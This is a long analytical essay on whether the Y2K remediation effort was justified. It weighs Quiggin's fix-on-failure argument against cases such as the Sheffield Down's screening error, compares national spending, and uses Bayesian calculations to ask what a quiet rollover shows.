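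The satellite failure could not have happened without the repair, so it is not part of the untreated case. Other fixes also caused problems. The Senate committee's list of incidents includes wrong water bills in a Florida county after changes meant as Y2K fixes. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government pages of the Milwaukee directory because its new, compliant software had introduced errors. A count of what went wrong in January 2000 therefore includes some damage done by the repairs.

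An error at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield is much closer to an untreated case. The hospital used a computer system called PathLAN to estimate the risk that a baby would have Down's syndrome from a blood test, the mother's age and weight, and the length of the pregnancy. From 4 January 2000 the system calculated the mother's age wrongly. By the time the hospital found the error, on 24 May, about 4,000 women at nine hospitals had taken the test, and about 150 of them had received a low-risk result when their risk was high. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which reported the findings of the official inquiry, four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others decided belatedly to have abortions. An earlier report, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, gave the number of women affected as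 154 and noted that no other British hospital used PathLAN for this purpose.

Thomas writes that a health visitor uncovered the error after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but the dates make this very unlikely. Women took the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even those tested in the first week of January were not due until June. Chozos gives a different account in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a Glasgow University thesis with a case study of the incident. Staff outside the laboratory became worried because so few high-risk results were coming back. One nurse began tracking her own patients' results, and early attempts to alert the laboratory failed. An audit then exposed the fault. Laboratory staff had attributed the odd results to a different mix of women, and the inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well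 for years.

At Sheffield, PathLAN kept running and producing plausible numbers, so the error lasted more than four months and probably did more harm than any of the known crashes from that January. A fault can hurt people without interrupting any service, though arguments about Y2K usually concern power cuts and frozen bank accounts. Faults that don't interrupt service are also the most likely to be missing from the record, because nobody looks for them until someone becomes suspicious.

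More than 7,000 small American merchants also entered 2000 without a needed repair, an upgrade to their card-processing software that the supplier had told users about in February 1999. In the first days of January their customers received more than 470,000 duplicate charges. The card companies refused to settle these merchants' transactions until the merchants upgraded, and by 19 January more than 5,800 had done so, according to Willemssen. Fixing on failure worked reasonably well here because the supplier had already written the fix.

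### Checking the lists

Thomas also reproduces a long list of failures from the web, the most alarming of which is 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The claim comes from a news item that its publisher has since removed, and official reports do not support it. The Senate committee lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants and problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones. In Japan it lists faults in monitoring equipment and one in an electrical substation at a nuclear plant. The most serious fault it lists was in Ukraine, where a system failure at a nuclear plant cut power generation by 45 per cent. None of these was a shutdown. Willemssen likewise knew of no reported Y2K error that had interrupted American energy supplies.

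The committee lists faults at nuclear plants in all four countries, so the 15 may have begun as a count of faults that somebody later described as shutdowns. This is only a guess, and the nuclear regulators' own incident records would be better evidence than either list. Thomas also lists the shutdown of an oil pumping station at Yumurtalik, which supposedly cut off supplies to Istanbul, but the committee's entry for Turkey has only minor glitches in hospital equipment and factories.

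The committee's list has its own weaknesses. Staff compiled it partly from news reports and could not verify every incident or attribute it to Y2K. For example, it includes a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, with no explanation. Willemssen describes a reported fault in a hospital dispensing system that the Food and Drug Administration investigated and found to be false. On the other hand, 32 countries told the Cooperation Center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. The lists thus include some incidents that don't belong and omit others that do. They are good enough to rule out a large hidden disaster, but not to give a failure rate.

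### Would services have stopped, and would the stoppages have spread?

The evidence that faults were common is strong, at least in business software and payment equipment. The evidence that they would have stopped important services is patchier. In September 2000, Congress's auditors made the cautious claim in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that critical services "could have been disrupted" if government or industry had neglected the repairs, without estimating the probability.

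The UK Government estimated that if the Inland Revenue's main tax collection systems had failed, the Treasury would have received £10–15 million less each day. Dealing with the failure might have cost ten times the £30 million that the department spent on Y2K. This calculation assumes that the systems fail, so it gives a good reason to check them but isn't evidence that their faults would have stopped tax collection.

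Many services can also run without their computers for a while. Guam's replacement systems for food stamps and several other welfare programmes were not ready in time, so officials processed the cases by hand. A power station in Kazakhstan that could not afford new systems ran one of its processes manually from 1 January, even though each power unit had 250 devices to control. A department with 300 cheques a month can easily work by hand, but it is hard to imagine how the Inland Revenue could have collected £180 billion a year that way.

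People who worked on the problem still disagree about what would have failed. Bill Roth, then at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* that little would probably have happened beyond wrong birth dates and misdated cheques. Another interviewee, Aaron, thought that perhaps 70 per cent of the concern had been unfounded, but he gave an example from finance that is harder to dismiss. If two firms agree a trade and one firm's computer gets the date wrong, the trade is void. If this happened across a market, many customers would believe they owned shares that nobody had bought for them.

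Anderson had seen some of what happens when firms lose their computers. In the early 1990s a bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days because both their main and backup sites were inside the police cordon. Consultants who sold disaster recovery had long claimed that the average firm would not survive such a loss, but there were no reports of any firm going out of business. This is evidence that companies can survive losing their computers. It is less reassuring about Y2K, because the rest of London was still working and the firms could buy new machines.

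There is very little evidence either way on the remaining claim, that stoppages would have spread. One entry in the Senate committee's list describes cascading failures in Pakistan's electricity transmission lines, but the committee did not establish that Y2K caused them. Thomas, who thinks the danger was real, gives two reasons why cascades did not happen. First, the largest companies, which were part of the major supply chains, had given priority to repairing their systems and the connections between them. Second, systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, so supply chains had some slack. That slack would have existed even without the repairs.

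Nobody could find out in advance which reason mattered more. All the other services depended on electricity, and some of the experts Anderson consulted believed that its large central systems, such as those that dispatch power, could not be tested before the date. Nobody could set a whole economy's clocks forward as a test. The nearest substitute for such a test was the experience of countries that had made few repairs by late 1999.

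## Why did countries and firms that did little come through so well?

Officials expected serious trouble in the countries that started late. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the rollover. The United States and Australia announced plans to evacuate all but essential embassy staff from some of the least prepared countries. Almost nothing went wrong in these countries, which is the main evidence for Quiggin's 2005 argument that most of the world's Y2K spending was wasted.

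### The case for waiting

According to the standard account of Y2K, two-digit dates were everywhere and unrepaired systems would fail in large numbers. Quiggin argued that if this was right, Italy, Eastern Europe and most small firms should have suffered badly, because they had repaired so little. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern European governments had more pressing concerns and almost entirely ignored the problem. Yet Europe was plainly still working as midnight approached New York, and small businesses and schools reopened in January with few problems.

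Quiggin concluded that unrepaired systems rarely failed in ways that mattered, so most of the money spent repairing such systems elsewhere had achieved very little. In his view, fixing systems only after they failed would have been enough for all but "a few mission-critical systems requiring continuous real-time availability", such as an aeroplane's navigation computer.

Some organisations in the United States were unprepared too. Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* reported that, according to the government, more than a third of public school districts were not ready in October 1999 for faults that could affect heating, food service and teachers' pay. Some must have caught up by January, but probably not all.

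Fix on failure is a bet about costs. For a single system, waiting is cheaper if

p × (L + R) < C,

where C is the cost of checking and repairing the system in advance, p is the chance that it fails if left alone, L is the loss while it is down, and R is the cost of repairing it afterwards.

Quiggin, posting on a group blog as John Q (2006), restated his view in *The misallocation of scepticism*, and several readers with computing experience disagreed. One of them, Cian, guessed that a repair costs about ten times as much after a failure as before it. Even if that is right, waiting can still be cheaper. Suppose a firm has 100 programs and would pay $1,000 to check and repair each one in advance, $100,000 in all. If it waits and three of them fail, it pays $10,000 for each repair, or $30,000. Waiting is cheaper unless the failures also cost the firm more than $70,000 in lost business. They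 probably wouldn't cost that much for a small firm that can write its invoices by hand, but they easily could for a bank.

Cian also pointed out that if many systems failed at once, companies would bid against one another for the few programmers who knew COBOL. This is a more serious problem for Quiggin, because R and L then depend on what others have done. In an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), a US government newsletter, Koskinen said the feared shortage of programmers never appeared. But that was after several years of repairs, during which people had found quicker methods and moved on to the next system as they finished each one.

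Another reader, Michael Sullivan, had managed computing at a small company. The company only bought a couple of books, spent about a day auditing its critical systems, and stocked up on supplies. Sullivan had estimated about a 2 per cent chance of significant trouble with a major supplier. He thought the outcome was so mild because computers nearly always work inside a human organisation, so when one fails, people have more work but the business carries on. This is only one firm, but the explanation fits what Anderson found at Cambridge.

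### What Quiggin has said since

In a retrospective 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin wrote that people's views of Y2K depend largely on where they were working at the time. He was on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, and he thought the recommended checks were massive overkill. He had some success persuading the board to put more of the effort into general risk management.

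Readers again offered counterexamples. One had written software for pathology laboratories in the late 1990s and had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples perish and some tests are urgent, so laboratories must quickly clear the backlog from even a short failure. Quiggin replied that such cases confirmed his point, because he had always exempted mission-critical systems. He would not exempt software for calculating capital gains tax, because such calculations go wrong for all sorts of reasons, he wrote, and people mostly fix them when they do.

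Quiggin's exemption seems to have grown. In 2005 he exempted a few systems that had to run continuously. In the later exchange he exempts the mission-critical systems of big organisations if they rely on correct dates, which would include much of a bank's software. He does not present this as a change of mind, but the wider exemption means he can call less of the spending wasted, especially since large organisations did much of it.

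### How untreated was Italy?

Italian organisations spent money on Y2K, but Quiggin's comparison works best if they did almost nothing about it. International Data Corporation estimated how much Italy and other countries spent in 1999. The Cooperation Center divided these estimates by the number of telephone lines in each country, a rough proxy for the number of digital systems, and Thomas reproduces three of the results.

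| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On these figures Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, which is a long way from nothing. But they cover only one year. International Data Corporation put total American spending at $134 billion, so 1999 accounted for only about a quarter of it. Over the whole period the United States spent roughly

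$134 billion / 172 million lines ≈ $780 per line.

Even if Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, its total was about $97 per line, one eighth of the American figure. The true ratio depends on Italian spending in earlier years, which the table does not cover.

Telephone lines are also a poor measure of how many computers a country had. If Italy had half as many computers per line as the United States, the two countries spent about the same per computer in 1999. An Italian company that started late could also get more repairs for its money, because tools had improved. Both would mean that Italy repaired more than its spending per line suggests. A reasonable guess is that Italy did much less repair work than the United States, but not a negligible amount.

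In *Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky* (2000), Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000 and had good reason to defend the effort, insisted that large corporations in Italy and Spain had not ignored Y2K, even though their governments were less publicly active than those of Britain and the United States. Quiggin himself wrote that Italy confined its repairs to critical systems, which is very close to the policy he recommends. Italy's quiet January is therefore good evidence that a country could get by with repairing its critical systems and leaving most of the rest, but weak evidence about what would have happened if Italian banks had repaired nothing.

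Bulgaria comes closer to an untreated case. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) calculated the same index for 50 countries and found a range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center argued that the real range of spending was much narrower than it appeared, even though the highest figure was 159 times the lowest. On 4 January 2000 the national Y2K coordinators held a conference call, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized in *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000). Bulgaria reported no problems after people returned to work and said that its banks were operating normally. If the index is even roughly right, Bulgaria got through with hardly any spending, but it is hard to know how much it had that could fail.

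### Fewer computers

Koskinen thought most developing countries had very little at risk. Their power stations and telephone exchanges were automated, but with analogue equipment that used gauges instead of digital readouts and had no calendar. Bruce McConnell, the director of the Cooperation Center, told the same National Communications System newsletter that most countries did not use vulnerable digital controls to produce power or run telephone networks. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that little was known about how far other countries had automated such services. Lacking this information, American forecasters had apparently assumed that these services worked the same way abroad as in the United States.

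Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that, on the standard account, less advanced countries that made significant use of computers should have fared worst, because they relied more on old mainframes and code from the 1970s and 1980s.

Quiggin is right about Italy. His point about old code is less convincing, because a country that is behind in computing may have bought mainframes in the 1970s and kept them, or it may have bought few computers until the 1990s and so have little old code. His prediction applies only to the first kind of country, and he gives no figures for the age of the software in any country.

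McConnell's explanation also supports Quiggin, perhaps more than McConnell intended. He said that digital computers in power and telecommunications mainly supply management information, so their failure can slow work down but doesn't cut off service. If he was right, the same would be true of many American power stations, and the fear of widespread blackouts was exaggerated everywhere. McConnell conceded that experts might have overestimated the vulnerability of such systems "by a little bit". But a country with few computers in its power stations may still have a central bank, a tax office and large employers that cannot work without business software.

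### Borrowed repairs

Many defenders of the effort argue that other people's repairs protected the unprepared, an effect economists call a spillover. A software company that corrects a product for its American customers can send the same correction to customers in Seoul or Moscow. The Conversation argues that patches distributed worldwide benefited South Korea and Russia, which had reputedly done little, as well as small businesses. Koskinen said that many manufacturers supplied patches free of charge.

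Multinational companies also helped with repairs in other countries. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated these companies' influence on the countries where they operated. Motorola said that its $225 million Y2K budget included help for its suppliers in Asia. It also paid staff overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year. Some of the repairs that kept Italy running may therefore have appeared in the accounts of American companies.

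Quiggin has two objections to the idea that countries that did little benefited from repairs made elsewhere. In 2005 he wrote that such spillover does not fit the claim that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. If the danger lay in each lift and fax machine, a repair in Chicago could not protect a building in Milan. He also asked why Australia had spent A$12 billion if it could have benefited from American work instead.

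The point about individual devices is sound, but it does not apply to packaged software. The supplier of an accounting package can fix it once for every customer, and small firms mostly use packages. So spillover could explain why small firms had so little trouble with their software. It does not explain why their lifts kept working, but tests had shown by 1999 that lifts were never at risk.

The question about Australia is harder to answer. As with the repair tools, somebody had to pay for the patches first. That justifies the early spending by software companies and their largest customers, but not every later customer's spending, and a country that writes little of the world's software might well have done better to wait. Spillover can therefore support both the claim that Y2K was dangerous and Quiggin's claim that Australia overspent.

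Spillover cannot protect one important kind of software, the programs a firm writes for itself. Bill Mundt, who worked for an international group monitoring banks' preparations, told the newsletter that each bank relied on such programs and that no ready-made patch would fix them. Either Italian programmers repaired an Italian bank's own code, or the code had few dangerous faults, or it failed and the bank hid the result. Repair seems the most likely, given the spending figures and the attention that the world's central banks were paying to the problem. A comparison of banks that had repaired their own programs with banks that had not could have tested this, but by January 2000 there were probably very few banks of any size that had not.

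### The advantage of starting late

Late starters could also use what others had already learned. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. In 1997 and 1998 people thought lifts might stop, but about a year of testing showed that they would not, so an organisation that began in 1999 could skip the tests. Chemical plants got similar help in mid-1999, when an industry association and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that named the vulnerable systems and explained how to fix them. A plant without any of those systems had little to worry about.

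Late starters also had powerful code-checking tools that were unavailable in 1998, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Someone on the coordinators' call said the outcome might have been very different if the date had come six months earlier. The Senate committee believed that outsiders had underestimated how much repair was done in the last two months of 1999.

Some precautions cost almost nothing and so would hardly have shown up in spending figures. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University noted that operators shut down a great deal of equipment for the rollover, since some of it was vulnerable only at that moment. Elsewhere, companies switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Judging by its accounts, a plant that took such steps without changing any code would seem to have done nothing, although its managers had dealt with the danger.

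Umpleby also thought the success of the late starters needed explaining, because research on software projects had found that the best predictor of a late finish is a late start. One explanation is that information spread unusually fast, by email and on websites. Another is that there was less to do than people had thought, and Umpleby says that embedded systems turned out to be less of a problem than expected. He gives some weight to both explanations.

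Quiggin's question about Australia also applies here, because starting early looks like a mistake if late starters did just as well for less money. Koskinen said that the large banks would never have finished if everybody had waited until early 1999. US federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still working as fast as they could in the middle of 1999. His argument is persuasive for organisations with millions of lines of their own code, but much less so for a chain of shops or a school, which could have waited for published guidance.

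Late starters often learned that they could leave a system alone, which makes it difficult to say which of the early tests were wasted. The engineers who first tested a particular model of lift and found nothing wrong produced useful information, because every other owner of that model could then skip the test. Anyone who repeated the test after the result was public wasted money. An accountant would have recorded both tests as the cost of checking a lift that turned out to be fine.

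### Failures that nobody reported

Perhaps the unprepared did have failures and kept quiet about them. The President's Council, quoted by Quiggin, wrote that firms naturally tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public was unaware of virtually all of them. A few such problems came up on the coordinators' call of 4 January, when Chile and Morocco mentioned invoicing problems in small companies and Iceland mentioned faults in a small number of personal computers.

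Quiggin's best reply is that if a small firm has a fault, repairs it in an afternoon and never tells anyone, then its policy of fixing on failure has worked. The Council came close to agreeing when it wrote that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anybody.

The official counts were certainly incomplete. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan required institutions in even its remotest regions to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K. McConnell said most other countries had probably asked only about serious faults. But Japan's reporting system may have been the most thorough in the world, and Japan reported no problems when people went back to work, so it is unlikely that poor reporting elsewhere hid many serious stoppages.

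Quiggin's argument tends to leave out the cost of hidden failures. Rwanda's customs system failed, and officials expected to work by hand until March. Nobody added up what repairs and lost invoices cost small firms in January 2000, so nobody can compare the cost of fixing systems after they fail with the cost of preparing them. His argument also doesn't cover errors that go unnoticed, as at Sheffield, because a firm can't fix a failure it hasn't found.

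### What could 1999 predict?

Quiggin argues that the evidence for fix on failure was already decisive by the middle of 1999. Many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year without significant Y2K problems. He cites Gartner's estimate that 35 per cent of all failures would occur during 1999, which would leave 65 per cent, or nearly twice as many, for later. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin wrote that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, "even in the absence of additional remediation".

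Zero is indeed the best single estimate, but there is some uncertainty around it. Suppose that critical failures occur independently of one another, and that the expected number in 1999 is λ. Under the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare events, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−λ).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3. So a year with no critical failures is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an expected number of up to 3. Scaling up to the failures still to come gives an upper bound of

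3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6.

Quiggin's retrospective gives Gartner's share as about 30 per cent, which raises the bound to 7. If 1999's failures were spread evenly, only half of them would have occurred by the middle of the year. At that point 17.5 per cent of all failures would have occurred, with 82.5 per cent still to come, and the bound would have been about 14.

These are small numbers for the whole world. Five or six critical failures might include a regional power cut but would not bring down an economy. If the assumptions hold, Quiggin was right to rule out mass failure.

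The assumptions are doubtful, though. Gartner expected different kinds of failure at different times, and a chart that the Senate committee reprinted has a separate spike for embedded systems. Accounting software processes future dates, so it can fail early, but a factory controller that uses only today's date cannot fail until the problem date arrives. The good record of accounting software in 1999 was therefore weak evidence that factory controllers would work. The Poisson calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but people feared Y2K because one date could cause many failures at once.

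Repairs affected the 1999 record as well. Organisations had worked first on the systems that would fail first, so what Quiggin observed was partly the result of treatment. Suppose that repairs had removed 90 per cent of the critical failures due in 1999. Then three expected failures among the treated systems would correspond to 30 without treatment, and the bound for later failures without any repairs becomes

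5.6 / 0.1 = 56.

If the repairs had removed 99 per cent, the figure would be about 560. Nobody knows the right percentage. The 1999 record was good evidence that the world, with its systems repaired, would get through January 2000 without a disaster. But it could justify stopping work in mid-1999 only if the systems due to fail in 2000 were already in as good a state as those due to fail in 1999. Many organisations had deliberately left the systems due to fail in 2000 until later.

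This difficulty applies much less to the poorly prepared organisations that started their financial year without trouble, because they had made few repairs. They are Quiggin's best evidence, but he does not say how many there were or what systems they used.

### Blame, lawsuits and overspending

If much of the spending was unnecessary, why did so many experienced managers approve it? Quiggin argues that the risks to managers were lopsided. Those who argued for fix on failure would get a little credit for saving money if all went well and a great deal of blame if anything broke, while those who repaired everything were safe, since a quiet January could always count as a success. He doesn't think that consultants and computer companies simply lobbied for the spending, although they profited from it.

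Koskinen said that after a major failure in January 2000, no company could have defended itself by pointing to the money it had saved. An interviewee in a National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K work said that every effort was meant to lower risk, and that this "drove all the decisions we made". Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British Y2K project expected the effects to be small but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the work done.

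Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Quiggin writes that American juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly ignores a small risk. Y2K was easy for jurors to understand, and a company could fix it completely if it paid enough, so one that chose to wait would have had almost no defence. He uses this to explain why the alarm was confined to English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common.

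The spending index does not fit that last claim well. Sweden, which is neither English-speaking nor a common-law country, had the highest figure of the 50 countries in 1999, well above that of the United States. The Senate committee also cites some analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Sweden also had the most telephones per person of any country in the index, which suggests that dependence on technology explains at least part of the pattern. Lawsuits may explain some of the rest.

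An incentive to overspend does not show that the danger was false. A doctor who is afraid of being sued will order extra tests for a disease whether it is common or rare, so we can't infer from the doctor's fear how common the disease is. Similarly, managers would have spent heavily whether or not the danger was real, so the size of the spending is poor evidence of danger.

There were also pressures to do less. Senior managers ignored the problem for years, and Brown and Campbell expected firms in competitive markets to accept some risk of failure because they could not easily pass on their costs. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, found it surprising that companies and governments championed precaution over Y2K when they routinely oppose it over global warming. Perhaps companies and governments took Y2K more seriously because they had seen the faults in their own systems.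 Another reason may be that a company that neglected Y2K would suffer the losses itself, whereas most of the harm from its carbon emissions falls on other people.

Insurers would not cover Y2K losses except on near-impossible terms, which Guenier took as a sign that the risk was serious. But insurers also avoid risks they cannot estimate, and Guenier admitted that in retrospect they could have made a lot of money. In defence of the effort, he also said he knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more. But one would also expect this of managers who had nothing to gain by stopping.

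### The first repairs and the last

Much of the dispute comes from treating the spending as a single purchase. A company with 1,000 systems might spend $2 million repairing the 50 it depends on, which prevents $20 million in losses, and $8 million checking the other 950, which prevents $1 million in losses. The whole project costs $10 million and prevents $21 million in losses. The directors can truthfully say it was worth the money, while a critic can also truthfully say that $8 million went on work that did not pay for itself.

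Koskinen and Guenier mostly defend the whole project, while Quiggin mostly attacks the checks on the other 950 systems. The Cooperation Center ends its own list of lessons by praising the world for tackling critical infrastructure first and saving less critical problems for later, which is very nearly fix on failure for the minor systems.

Few people have estimated how much of the money went on worthwhile repairs, and none of the estimates here comes from a measurement. Koskinen said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of believed it could have done as well with 50 per cent less. These organisations had the most to lose, and they were judging their own decisions. In Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor, estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was on target. Quiggin says that most of it was wasted.

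The division is also easier to make in hindsight. In 1997 the imaginary company did not know which 50 systems mattered, and it had to pay for an inventory to find out. Some of the cost of looking at the other 950 therefore belongs with the valuable repairs. But once the company had its list, it could have stopped checking the others. The later checks, such as a third letter to a photocopier supplier, are the hardest to defend.

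### The missing evaluation

No government published a proper evaluation, which would have compared the cost of the repairs with the losses they prevented, separately for different kinds of system. Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and, according to Quiggin, did not try to weigh benefits against costs. The President's Council in the United States published about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. The UK Government's report, subtitled "Realising the Benefits of Y2K", included a full list of benefits, such as better inventories and contingency plans. These are worth having but do not show what would have failed without the repairs.

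The coordinators' call of 4 January 2000 suggests how this came about. Mexico reported that people had begun to call Y2K "much ado about nothing". The Dutch participant proposed exchanging statistics to prove how valuable the work had been. McConnell wanted help from independent academics, but the group also wanted a report by early February. The World Bank's coordinator warned that a detailed study would be difficult in that time, and someone doubted that four weeks was enough for a credible document. The Cooperation Center published its 83-page report on 16 February. Four outside reviewers had read the drafts, but the Center's own steering committee approved the final version. The report concluded that the full extent of the threat would never be known.

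Later studies mostly addressed other questions. According to the National Academies, a main recommendation of the US auditors' retrospective was that agencies apply what they had built for Y2K to other computer risks. *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington 2002), a study for the research organisation RAND, did examine whether the massive effort had been justified. It drew on published work, interviews with computer experts and a workshop for people who had taken part in the repairs. These are good sources on how the work went, but they can't show how unrepaired systems fared. The study's main conclusions concern future research on protecting infrastructure.

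Phillimore and Davison asked why governments acted so quickly and what environmental campaigners could learn from it. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* treats the responses to the millennium bug and terrorism as a sign that societies had stopped asking how probable a danger was and asked only whether it was possible. This is a fair criticism of the wilder forecasts, but it applies much less to the organisations that tested their systems and found faults.

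Luis Villa, a reader who replied to Quiggin in 2006, doubted that a peer-reviewed assessment had ever been possible. Each large organisation had its own old software and had to audit it to find any date faults, and there was no typical program for researchers to examine. Companies would also have been reluctant to show outsiders their code. These are real obstacles to a forecast, but in January 2000 researchers could have started a simpler study. They could have chosen a few hundred small firms in one industry, asked each what it had repaired and how much it had spent, and recorded every date fault over the following year. Firms that had done nothing were easy to find. The researchers could also have learned how much other people's patches protected firms by recording packaged software separately from programs the firms had written themselves.

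Umpleby had expected academic interest to rise sharply in January 2000 because he assumed there would be at least some significant disruptions to study. The lack of disruption also needed studying, but interest collapsed among the press and the public. Businesses and governments began to disband their Y2K teams that month. The Senate committee dissolved itself on 29 February, and the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day.

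## What can a quiet outcome show about how hard a problem was?

Without a proper evaluation, both sides had to argue mostly from the quiet rollover. A short calculation shows how much they can conclude from that fact alone.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose that people work on a problem before a deadline, the deadline passes quietly, and exactly one of these is true:

- A: the problem was harmless if left alone.
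- B: it was serious, but the effort people made solved it.
- C: it was too hard for the effort people made.

Before the rollover, Quiggin held something close to A for most systems, Koskinen came to hold B, and Gary North was sure of C. Many people could not choose between B and C. Martyn Thomas recalls that airlines did not know whether their aircraft would fail in flight.

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise such opinions when evidence arrives. In the form given by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, it is

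posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

The prior is the probability we gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. We multiply the two for each hypothesis, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. The scaled results are the posteriors, our revised probabilities.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Let the priors be 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. If the problem was harmless, a quiet outcome is almost certain, say 0.98, with a little room for damage done by the repairs. If it was serious but solved, the chance is 0.90, because repair teams may have missed something. If the effort fell short, only luck could keep things quiet, and the chance is 0.10. Then

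A: 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294

B: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360

C: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030.

These add up to 0.684, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of about 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04.

So the quiet outcome nearly rules out C, the view that the problem was too hard for the effort. But it barely changes the odds of A against B, which go from 0.75 to 0.82, because a quiet January was likely under both.

A and B both became more probable because C became less probable. This may be why, as Quiggin recalls, everyone claimed victory. A sceptic might start with 80 per cent on A, 15 on B and 5 on C, and a defender of the repairs with 5 per cent on A, 80 on B and 15 on C. After a quiet rollover, the sceptic's confidence in A would rise to 85 per cent and the defender's confidence in B to 92. The same event would make each more confident in their original view, without either making a mistake.

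We can also learn little from the outcome about how much effort B required. A quiet January was very likely if half the work would have been enough, and still fairly likely if all of it was only just enough. Even someone certain that the repairs prevented a disaster can't tell from the outcome whether the repairs cost twice as much as they needed to.

### A place that made no effort

To separate A from B, we need a case where they imply different outcomes, such as a place where nobody made any repairs. Anderson noticed before the rollover that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. The companies used similar equipment, so Anderson wrote that "they could not both be right!" Either British industry was being swindled or some countries were heading for severe disruption. Within England,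 Anderson's local water company was spending about £30 million, while a comparable company in the north was spending about one per cent of that.

Suppose, then, that a place that made no effort also has a quiet January. If the problem was harmless (A), the chance of this is still 0.98. If it was serious, the chance is perhaps 0.20 under both B and C, because it doesn't matter whether an effort would have been adequate if nobody made one. Updating the earlier posteriors gives about 0.79 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C.

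| Hypothesis | Prior | After the quiet outcome | After a quiet place with no effort | The same, if spillover is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless if left alone | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| B: serious but solved | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| C: too hard for the effort | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A quiet rollover in this one untreated place multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, while the quiet rollover in places that had made repairs multiplied them by only 1.09. That is why Quiggin's argument from Italy and small firms is the sceptics' best, and why it matters so much whether Italy was really untreated. If a country repaired its critical systems without publicity, or had few computers that could fail, a quiet January there was likely even if Y2K was serious, and the 0.20 is too low.

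### Protection that crosses between cases

Spillover weakens the comparison in the same way. If other people's patches reached the untreated place, it could stay quiet even though the problem was serious. Suppose this raises the chance of a quiet January under B from 0.20 to 0.70. Under C the chance stays at 0.20, because repairs that don't work at home won't protect anybody abroad. The posteriors for A, B and C are then about 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01, so A and B are nearly equally probable again.

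Medical researchers have the same difficulty with vaccines. If nearly every child in a school is vaccinated, the few who aren't may stay healthy because they never meet anyone with the disease. A doctor who compared the two groups would find little difference and might conclude that the disease was rare or the vaccine useless. Comparing the groups shows how well a treatment works only if the untreated group doesn't benefit from it too.

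A large number of quiet countries can't make up for this if the same patches protected all of them. Suppose that Y2K was serious and that spillover was all or nothing. Patches either protected every unprepared country, giving each a 0.98 chance of a quiet January, or protected none, leaving each with a 0.20 chance. If the probability that patches protected every country is 0.64, the first country's chance of a quiet January is 0.70, as before. But if that country is quiet, the probability that patches protected every country rises to about 0.90. The second country's chance of a quiet January is then also about 0.90, so a quiet January there separates A from B no better than the original rollover did. On these numbers, even a hundred quiet countries would not raise the probability of A above about 0.56.

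Spillover also leaves a gap in Anderson's argument. The British and Korean companies could both have been right if suppliers fixed their products for customers who demanded it and then sent the fixes to everyone. In that case, the Koreans would have been right to wait only because the British were paying. Anderson found something like this at Cambridge, where manufacturers had patched all the most expensive equipment.

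Researchers can get around this difficulty by looking at cases that could not have benefited from outside help, such as unrepaired programs that a firm wrote for itself, or unrepaired machines tested with their clocks set forward.

### The rat preventers

*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) is a short parable about a German town just before the year 1000. A rumour spreads that the new era will bring rats into the public buildings, and people have already seen a few in the town hall basement and the stables. The town hires rat preventers at great expense. The year 1000 arrives without rats, and the embarrassed city fathers ask what they have paid for. The preventers reply that there were no rats because they prevented them.

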